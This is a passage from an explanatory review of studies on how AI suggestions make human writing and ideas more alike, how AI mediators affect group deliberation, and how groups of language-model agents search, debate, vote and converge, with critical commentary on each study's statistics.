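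Even short AI suggestions can make texts more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

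The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Indians moved further towards Americans' unassisted style than Americans did towards theirs. Texts also became more alike within each country.

Agarwal and colleagues treated every pair of texts as a separate observation, although each text appears in dozens of pairs, so their very small p-values overstate the evidence. But a different analysis also suggests that AI made Indian and American writing more alike. They trained a program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

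The AI's suggestions are a likely reason. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these and wrote about what they liked, but their descriptions still changed. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described worship and its religious meaning, while those who used AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Participants wrote faster with AI, so here too individuals benefited.

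### How similar different models' answers are

Shared sources would be less of a problem if people used different assistants and these gave different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models give different answers. They gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions and collected 50 answers from each model to each request.

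When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page, and two from different companies used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Switching to another assistant may therefore add less variety than users expect.

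Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures are hard to interpret without a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. Answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72.

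This explains much but not all of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found. Pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models.

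Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics, and the AI answers about time were among the least varied. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be repetitive too. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Two other studies did compare models with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that people working without AI produced the most varied product ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers had three families of models imitate a pool of human writers, using personas based on the writers' real backgrounds. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human one.

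### Ways to keep or add variety

Users can get more varied answers by changing what they ask for. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and more answers were hard to classify.

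Instructions can also backfire. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that asking a model to make its ideas bolder over several rounds greatly reduced their variety. Giving the model problems that people had already chosen and asking for new solutions worked better.

The timing of AI use also matters. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* reports an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some wrote without AI, some received ideas from AI, and others used AI to refine their own ideas. Receiving ideas made the metaphors less varied as a collection, but refining did not. Non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. As in the nominal group technique, people seem to preserve more variety if they think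 for themselves first.

AI ideas can even make a group's ideas more varied. In Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues' *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), 844 people suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, they ranked a list of examples. In the control condition, these were the six latest ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so.

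When people saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas were slightly to moderately more varied than in the control condition. The ideas were no more creative on average, according to a program trained to predict human ratings. In the control condition, ideas became more alike as each participant drew on the last few. Seeing many AI ideas appears to have stopped this convergence.

Different comparison groups may explain why this result seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser's. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who used AI with writers who worked alone, so AI introduced a shared source. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants already shared a source because they saw each other's ideas, and AI added material from outside the group. These participants also only read the AI's ideas among other examples, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers requested an idea to start from. An assistant may therefore help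 a team whose members already think alike but make independent workers' ideas more similar.

Combining people and AI can also help with a search that has a correct answer. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups made up of people, Gemini 2.5 agents or both tried to find a hidden word. The mixed groups benefited from the combination. Groups that combined Gemini 2.5 with GPT-5.1 benefited similarly, but they performed worse overall than the groups of people and AI.

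Developers could also build variety into the advice itself. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* models an assistant that recommends a research strategy drawn at random from the top tenth of performers, instead of always recommending the best one. This resembles Wu's rule of copying anyone who is doing better. Another version tells each scientist which single change would most improve their current strategy, so scientists with different strategies can receive different advice.

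### Scientists who use AI

AI may also help individual scientists while narrowing what scientists study collectively. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million research papers. According to Physics World, these appeared between 1980 and 2025 in six fields, including physics, biology and medicine. They used a language model to identify papers whose research had used AI. Compared with experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 on a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect.

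Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, moved towards areas with the most data and led to less engagement among follow-on papers. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* calls the result "lonely crowds", meaning popular topics that many people work on with little interaction.

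Hao and colleagues observed which scientists used AI but did not assign anyone to use it. Scientists with more money, larger teams or more ambition may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot, so the gap in output doesn't show how much AI would help a given scientist. Topics with plenty of data may also attract AI users because those topics were already growing.

Most of the study period also came before chat assistants, so "AI" here largely means methods for analysing data rather than chatbots that suggest what to study. Scientists who use these methods may converge because the methods need large data sets, even if each team builds its own model. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI use is associated with narrower research than that a shared source of ideas causes the narrowing.

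*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research that used AI tended to be more novel and to be cited more, although this depended on how researchers used it. Both findings could be right, because individual papers can become more novel while the field as a whole covers less ground. Similarly, the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study seemed more novel to readers but were more alike.

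### AI that mediates between people

An AI assistant can change a conversation without adding its own opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political chat an assistant that suggested changes to that person's messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their policy positions.

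In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a mediator with a larger role in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. The members of each group, usually five people, never spoke to each other. Each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the members the leading statements. The members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for another vote.

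All messages passed through a single hub, but this hub's statements depended on what every member had sent. Tessler and colleagues measured how well the system worked in three ways:

- **Endorsement.** Members preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals.
- **Agreement.** The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people simply read each other's opinions.
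- **Minority views.** Minorities made up 29% of members on average in groups that disagreed. By an analysis of the wording, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, and the revised ones gave them 36%.

Opinions still shifted towards the majority overall, despite the greater weight for minorities. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The rise in agreement may come from the procedure rather than from AI, because opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

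A mediator can become a shared source if many groups use the same one. Tessler and colleagues held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of them, although the evidence was weak for three of those. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers checked whether slanted statements had caused these shifts and found no reliable link (p = 0.15). This is evidence against a strong bias, but the check could have missed a weaker one.

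### Whether agreement brings better answers

Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether a group's view became more accurate. Most of their questions were about what the country should do, so there was often no correct answer to compare with. But opinions about policy can rest on false beliefs, and the system did not check facts. The researchers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement.

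*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay on the system, explains that the designers chose to focus on combining opinions fairly and set aside the quality of information. The essay suggests that a mediator could also help people find reliable sources, though this would give the mediator more influence over what they believe. It also warns that very large groups might end up with bland statements that everyone can accept. One proposed remedy is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, then combine the tables' statements in stages.

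People's satisfaction is not a good substitute for a test of accuracy. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities. Participants were about equally satisfied and felt about equally heard with and without an AI facilitator. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports that in other recent studies, people often preferred having a facilitator even though it rarely improved consensus. According to this review, facilitators could steer the outcome and create an "illusion of inclusion" without making participation more equal.

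*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) measured how often groups chose the correct candidate with and without an AI facilitator. Without one, 32.6% of groups did. Facilitating individual members and facilitating the group as a whole each raised this to 56.5% (26 of 46 groups in each case). The combined difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but the size of the benefit remains uncertain. Mediation can therefore improve accuracy as well as agreement, at least on tasks like this one, though more than 40% of groups with a facilitator still chose the wrong candidate.

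## Language-model agents searching and generating ideas together

Groups can also consist entirely of language-model agents, which are large language models that act in repeated steps and can read each other's messages. The agents are often copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, so they may all start with the same hunch, whereas human volunteers bring different hunches to a problem before anyone speaks. If the agents produce similar work, communication may not be the reason.

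### Sixteen copies on a hidden map

He and colleagues had 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, play Mason and Watts's map game on the same eight networks. As in the human game, players saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. The researchers told each agent that it was part of a network and should earn as many points as possible. They made 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty and used each map on all eight networks, for 480 games.

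The agents picked the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices. Sixteen people would have tried about 16 different places, but almost all the groups of agents tried only one, so their members had nothing to learn from neighbours in the second round. The shape of the network made no significant difference to the agents' payoffs (p = 0.62).

The researchers then added one sentence to the first round's instructions, telling agents to choose their first point at random. The average payoff per round rose by 9.44 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Shorter paths now helped, as they had helped people, because a network that spreads information quickly is useful only if its members have different things to report. Each additional step of average path length lowered the payoff by 1.37 points (p = 0.003). The networks with the shortest and longest paths therefore differed by about 2.3 points,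 a quarter of the gain from the added sentence.

The agents also copied more than people did, and their copying had less to do with how well they scored.

| | Default agents | Agents with a random start | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices close to a neighbour's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 54% |
| Correlation between copying and payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Average distance between members in the last round | 2–3 cells | 2–3 cells | 10 cells |

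Heavy copying doesn't fully explain the agents' results. He and colleagues also tested conventional search programs, which estimate the payoff of every position from the results so far. These programs copied about as often as the default agents and ended up just as close together. Yet they came within one point of the highest possible payoff in 91% to 99% of games, depending on the difficulty. Agents with a random start did so in 62% to 76% of games, and default agents in 25% to 54%. Among the programs, the correlation between copying and payoff was at least 0.87. This suggests that the language-model agents often moved towards their neighbours without giving enough weight to what the neighbours had earned.

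The experiment used one model and one set of instructions, so other models may not start at the centre. But the same problem could affect other comparisons of networks of identical agents, where the network may seem not to matter only because the agents all started in the same place.

### Research proposals from groups of agents

Unlike the map game, the task in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had no best answer, and the agents saw no scores. Groups of agents, usually three, discussed one of 20 areas of machine-learning research, such as robotics or causal reasoning, and then wrote a single research proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each kind of group and collected over 10,000 proposals. Most of the agents used DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024.

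To measure diversity, they used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a collection. Software first measures how similar each pair of proposals is, with 1 for identical content. It arranges these figures in a square table, divides them by the number of proposals and calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These add up to 1 and show how evenly the variety is spread over separate themes. The score is

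exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …))

For two proposals with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the proposals have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If they are identical, the score is 1. With a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38. Because proposals on one topic always overlap, a score of 3 for 50 proposals doesn't mean that a reader would count three ideas. But when five doctoral students judged which of two collections was more diverse, the score matched their judgments 87% of the time.

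Chen and colleagues report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven, although total diversity within a topic rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Diversity per agent is this total divided by the number of agents in each group, so it would have dropped to 0.44 even if the total hadn't changed. Each group wrote only one proposal, whatever its size. The result shows that adding agents is an inefficient way to get more variety, but not that the added agents made the proposals more alike.

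The researchers also gave agents different roles. The table shows the proposals' diversity across all 20 topics combined and their average quality, which an AI judge rated out of 10.

| Group | Effective number of ideas | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 |
| A senior leader with junior agents | 6.93 | 8.03 |
| A hierarchy of senior, mid-career and junior agents | 6.08 | 8.32 |
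| Researchers with no distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower diversity to authority, but the groups with a leader ranked second in diversity. The ranking also depends on the measure, because scores for all topics together partly reflect how far apart the topics are. Within a single topic, the gap between the student groups (2.76 on average) and the expert groups (2.20) was much smaller, and the groups with a leader fell to 2.29. When the researchers removed the hierarchy and varied only the agents' job descriptions, senior agents produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones.

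The best evidence that leaders matter is a within-topic comparison of groups with a leader and groups without roles. The groups without roles were more diverse at all three settings of the models' randomness, by 0.60 to 0.81. In the transcripts, leaders often assigned each colleague a subject, and the final proposal combined those subjects. However, the table above ranks the two kinds of group in the opposite order.

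The quality scores are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60 proposals from each kind of group, all written by DeepSeek-V3 agents. Chen and colleagues call the differences modest, but the gap between the student and expert groups is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. The judge also rated the students' proposals as the most workable, at 7.95 compared with 6.42 for the experts'. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI judges of research ideas proved unreliable, including one in which they rated unsound ideas as sound. It is therefore unclear how much worse, if at all, the more diverse groups' proposals were.

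### Whether discussion causes the narrowing

Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses mainly because of how agents interact, not because of limits in the models, but their results only partly support this.

Within a session, diversity rose from round to round, even as the group settled on a general direction. The narrowing appeared between sessions, where separate groups that never communicated with each other produced similar proposals. Discussion could still contribute to this narrowing if it leads each group to the same conventional proposal. But groups can also produce similar proposals because they consist of the same model and start from the same topic.

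Having agents write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, as in the nominal group technique, had mixed effects. It produced the most varied contributions at the start of the discussion. But among agents described as senior researchers, it lowered the diversity of the final proposals from 3.13 to 2.67, with a drop in all 20 topics. Among agents described as students, it made no clear difference (2.24 without separate drafts and 2.20 with them). One possible reason for the drop is that when agents speak in turn, an unusual idea from the first speaker can set the direction of the whole session. If three agents write separately, at least one is likely to suggest the most common idea, and the group may then choose it.

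Some groups split into random subgroups that changed every round. With DeepSeek-V3, this kept agents criticizing each other's ideas for longer, and diversity recovered partway through the discussion. With o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, subgroups reduced diversity. The comparison between models is rough because the agents' roles also differed.

Chen and colleagues say that GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in the same narrow region under every structure, which would suggest that the model was the cause, but their detailed results are less clear. GPT-5.1 groups scored 1.66 for diversity in a standard discussion, 2.53 with separate drafts and 2.82 when every agent saw the whole conversation from the start. Structure therefore made a large difference, but seeing more of the others' work went with more diversity. It is also hard to say how much narrower GPT-5.1 was than DeepSeek-V3,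 because the study gives two scores, 2.20 and 3.09, for what it describes as the same kind of DeepSeek-V3 group.

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) provide more direct evidence that communication can make agents' work more alike. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tasks that a program could score, and measured how different the solutions were before and after agents read each other's complete answers. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, and it fell as soon as the agents exchanged answers. Compared with working separately, debate slightly raised the scores of single-model teams, by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of mixed teams by 0.078. The mixed teams lost the differences that made mixing models useful, which copies of one model mostly lacked from the start.

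These effects are small and uncertain, with only five runs per condition in the main comparison. The content of the exchange also mattered. In one task, agents had to choose items without exceeding a weight limit. Going over the limit is an easy error to spot and fix. After debate, all ten mixed teams had a valid solution, compared with two of ten teams of a single model. In another task, agents had to find a forbidden pattern among many combinations of numbers. None of the mixed teams had a valid solution after debate, compared with six of the single-model teams.

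Agents can also narrow their search without any contact with each other. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on tasks such as writing a program for a coding contest. They compared one agent, four separate agents and a team of four that could see each other's programs. In all three arrangements, agents made smaller changes as their record of past attempts grew. After using four dollars' worth of computing, the single agent was changing only a few lines at a time.

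The researchers then took runs that had stalled on the contest task and either let them continue or erased everything except the best program. Over the next 30 attempts per agent, the continued runs improved by 1.4% to 1.9%. After erasure, the single agent improved by 4.5%, the separate agents by 7.0% and the team by 9.2%. The ranking of the three arrangements is uncertain because the researchers did only three runs of each kind and the results varied widely. But an agent's own history seems able to hold it back, much as a colleague's solution can.

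### Different starting points for newer models

Zhong and colleagues tested six models released between April 2025 and September 2026. Together, the models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Each agent searched a library of papers published before 2026 and wrote one proposal. In one condition, all 300 agents working on a research area received the same instructions. In another, the researchers also assigned each agent a topic. In a third, agents again had assigned topics, but the second half could read the first half's proposals.

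The researchers divided each proposal into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. They measured diversity as the share of these parts that no similar proposal in the group repeated, giving more weight to parts that rarely match. The table shows the average over four research areas for the two newest models.

| Condition | Qwen3.8-27B | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions for everyone | 33% | 53% |
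| Assigned topics | 67% | 80% |
| Assigned topics and access to earlier proposals | 69% | 81% |

Papers that human researchers published in 2026 scored 86%. Giving agents different topics, much like the random first choice on the map, closed much of the gap. Letting them read earlier proposals hardly changed diversity. That is some evidence that reading colleagues' work doesn't have to make agents' ideas more alike, although only half the agents could read the proposals and they didn't discuss them.

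The remaining gap is consistent with *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which found that AI-generated ideas covered 7.5% less ground than human papers in the same research areas. Ideas from different models or different agent software were only slightly further apart, so changing the model would not have closed the gap.

The proposals were varied, but they scored lower than human papers. Eleven reviewers, who didn't know which documents came from AI, rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers on a scale of 0 to 100. The proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. For expected success, the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. A group of agents can therefore cover many topics and still produce weak plans for most of them.

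### Teams that share what they have tried

When agents start alike, preventing them from communicating can waste effort on repeated work. In one test in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents that could not communicate tried to improve the training of a language model. Five of them found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and the group spent about a third of its budget on duplicates. A short message about what one agent had already tried could have led the others to try something else. Communication can add variety in such cases, as it did when Shore and colleagues' volunteers avoided repeating their neighbours' searches for facts.

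With this in mind, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, required each agent to announce an approach that nobody else had claimed. Agents then recorded their results and failures in a shared log. They could adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better, and they had to keep some variation of their own.

These teams, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules players have to work out. Newer models solve these games easily, so an older model leaves more room for communication to help. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average. With five independent agents, the chance that at least one would solve a game was 2.2%, and it took 33 of them to match the team. Nearly all the gain came from a few games. In one, agents working alone failed all 64 attempts, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the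 time.

In one packing task, a team of agents wrote a program to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most others, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to search more thoroughly. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The final program beat the best published score. The agents shared an idea rather than a finished solution, which left room for different versions of it.

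The teams had no advantage when each agent could make only a few moves. Two communicating agents also did no better than two independent ones on a set of programming tasks where agents had no reliable way to rank unfinished solutions. Park and colleagues also told the communicating agents to take different approaches, which independent agents could not coordinate. Some of the benefit may therefore come from that instruction, as it did in the map game.

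*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how many agents should share a conversation by comparing 100 agents working alone, in one team, and in ten separate teams of ten. Team members could read and post on a shared forum, and a program picked the best solution at the end. With Qwen3.8-27B, the ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

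The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts is on average

average score + a × standard deviation

where a is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The teams give up some of the benefit of having many attempts, but gain more from a higher average. One team of 100 has only a single attempt, so it gets no benefit from picking the best.

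Agents quickly copied their teammates. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. When agents are split into ten separate teams, this copying can draw only ten of them towards a poor solution, while the others keep searching. The arrangement resembles Derex and Boyd's partially connected groups, except that these teams never share what they find.

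More central control didn't help when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager who assigned work and collected reports. These teams did worse than lone agents on three tasks. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through the manager.

The evidence on very large teams is weaker. The researchers ran each size only one to five times, and the forum's index in the largest teams listed only the newest and unread posts. A better forum might help a team of 100 use older findings. The method also needs a program that can recognize the best solution. Without one, ten groups writing research proposals, for example, would still have to decide which proposal to pursue.

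## Language-model agents that must agree on an answer or a convention

When no program can pick out the best answer, a group of agents has to choose one itself. A common method is multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The group's answer is the one that most agents give at the end. For example, if three agents add up a bill to £48 and two get £52, the two may find their mistake when they read the others' working.

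In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues proposed a method in which every agent reads every other agent's answer. Gou and Liu (2026) report in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* that this improved accuracy on mathematical, strategic and factual questions. In 2024, Yunxuan Li and colleagues found that agents could do as well or better, with less computation, if each read only some of the others' answers.

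A debating group may outperform a single agent because its members exchange arguments, because they vote, or both. Voting alone can improve accuracy if the agents make different mistakes.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

To separate these effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also counted the agents' votes before any debate. Five copies of a small language model answered questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and everyday reasoning. These are the average scores for two models:

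| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Two rounds, fewer links | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The simple vote had the highest average for both models, and five rounds of debate did worse than two. But much of the gap comes from the arithmetic test, where the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time before debate and 76% after two rounds. Without that test, voting and two rounds of full debate both average about 73% for Qwen, and voting leads by 2.5 points for Llama. A larger Qwen model did about equally well with and without debate on the two tests it was given. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate added little to a vote than that it did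 harm.

Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why debate might not help. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of balls, each marked with an answer. Suppose an urn holds three balls with the right answer and two with a wrong one, so the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, the agent adds one ball for its own answer and one for each answer it read from other agents.

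If five such agents read each other's answers, three of the five will be right on average. The expected share of right balls after one round is then

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

The average share is the same as before. In a particular debate, four agents may happen to be right, which raises the share to 0.7, or only one may be right, which lowers it to 0.4, but these gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

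In this example, the vote can become less accurate although the average agent does not. Before the debate, the majority of the five agents is right 68% of the time. After one round, a new vote is right about 67% of the time, because the same initial answers have influenced all five agents, and an unlucky set of answers misleads them all.

The average agent's accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round in the experiments, as the model predicts. But the model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If a correct answer is easier to defend than a wrong one, debate should move agents towards the truth, as it did for the mixed teams in Ann and colleagues' weight-limit task, where errors were easy to spot.

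Another assumption is that an agent's neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, but an agent with better-informed neighbours can expect to improve. In a more general version of the model, individual agents' beliefs may drift, but a measure of the whole group's belief stays the same on average.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Hemmatian and colleagues describe one in which agents that exchanged opinions tended to converge on the accurate answer, apparently because the underlying models are biased towards correct information. They also describe agents that dropped a correct answer to match the majority. Telling agents to defend their own position could make this conformity worse.

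Choi and colleagues tried to prevent agents from abandoning right answers. In an idealized version, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised the Qwen agents' score after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, but the method only works if someone already knows the answers. In a practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. They scored 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but no better than the simple vote.

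### Different models that make the same mistakes

Adding agents to a vote doesn't help when most of them tend to give the same wrong answer. Using different models should help if their mistakes differ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this using hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

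Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The study's estimates for the first leaderboard imply that when an average pair of models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Someone who builds a group from the best available models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the mix of companies.

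Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models seem to share errors, since they would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't be used directly in the formula for the effective number of opinions.

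Shared errors also make it harder for models to check each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if employers had ranked them at random. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates, so the figure doesn't measure errors alone.

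*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper describes this as evidence that the group "knows" the answer. That may overstate the group's knowledge, because 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

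Debate can make shared mistakes harder to correct. If three of five agents begin with the same misconception, the other two see a majority against them, and the three see each other's agreement as support.

### How many agents to read, and for how long

If debate spreads both corrections and mistakes, the number of links should affect which spreads further. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with groups of seven agents that judged 448 claims already checked by the website Snopes. In each round, every agent gave a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. A formula then combined its verdict with those of its neighbours:

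support for "false" = (a × F + (1 − a) × G) / (a × C + (1 − a) × D)

Here C is the agent's own confidence and D is the sum of its neighbours' confidence. F equals C if the agent's verdict is "false" and 0 if it is "true". G is the part of D that comes from neighbours whose verdict is "false". The number a sets how much weight agents give to their own view. If the result is at least 0.5, the agent's new verdict is "false".

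When a was 0.25, groups of GPT-3.5 agents were right 70% of the time with two neighbours each and 75% with six. They also agreed sooner, after an average of 5 rounds instead of 6.5. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 78% for Llama 3.3. The researchers say only that standard errors were below 0.09, so a five-point gain in one model could be due to chance, but gains in all three are more convincing.

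However, when GPT-4o groups were wrong, more links between agents and less weight on an agent's own view made the groups more confident in the error. The formula helps explain why. Suppose an agent is 0.9 confident that a claim is false, and a is 0.75. If it has two neighbours who are each 0.6 confident that the claim is true, support for "false" is 0.69 and the agent keeps its verdict. With six such neighbours, support falls to 0.43 and the agent changes its verdict. A wrong early majority in a dense group can therefore win over a more confident dissenter, and once everyone agrees, no agent is left to question the answer.

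This formula adds up the neighbours' confidence, so extra links also reduce the relative weight of an agent's own view. The experiment therefore combines the effect of hearing from more neighbours with the effect of giving them more influence. It is also weaker evidence about free debate, where agents decide for themselves whether to change their answer.

Han and colleagues found another problem with central agents, which can agree more often with agents running the same model. In one test, a central GPT-3.5 agent heard from some GPT-3.5 agents and some GPT-4o agents. Its verdict matched the GPT-3.5 agents' 81% of the time and the GPT-4o agents' 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o agents were right slightly more often. Mixing models does little good if the agent making the decision mostly agrees with agents running its own model.

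Gou and Liu let a program choose the links between agents in every round instead of fixing them in advance. The program favoured senders that had been reliable, were confident, disagreed with the receiver or had relevant knowledge. Each of six GPT-3.5 agents received short messages from two others. The table compares this method with simpler ones on three sets of 300 questions. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost.

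| | Maths | Logic | Everyday reasoning | Tokens per maths question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 68.1% | 75.6% | 400 |
| Vote of six answers | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 2,500 |
| Debate in a fixed ring | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 |
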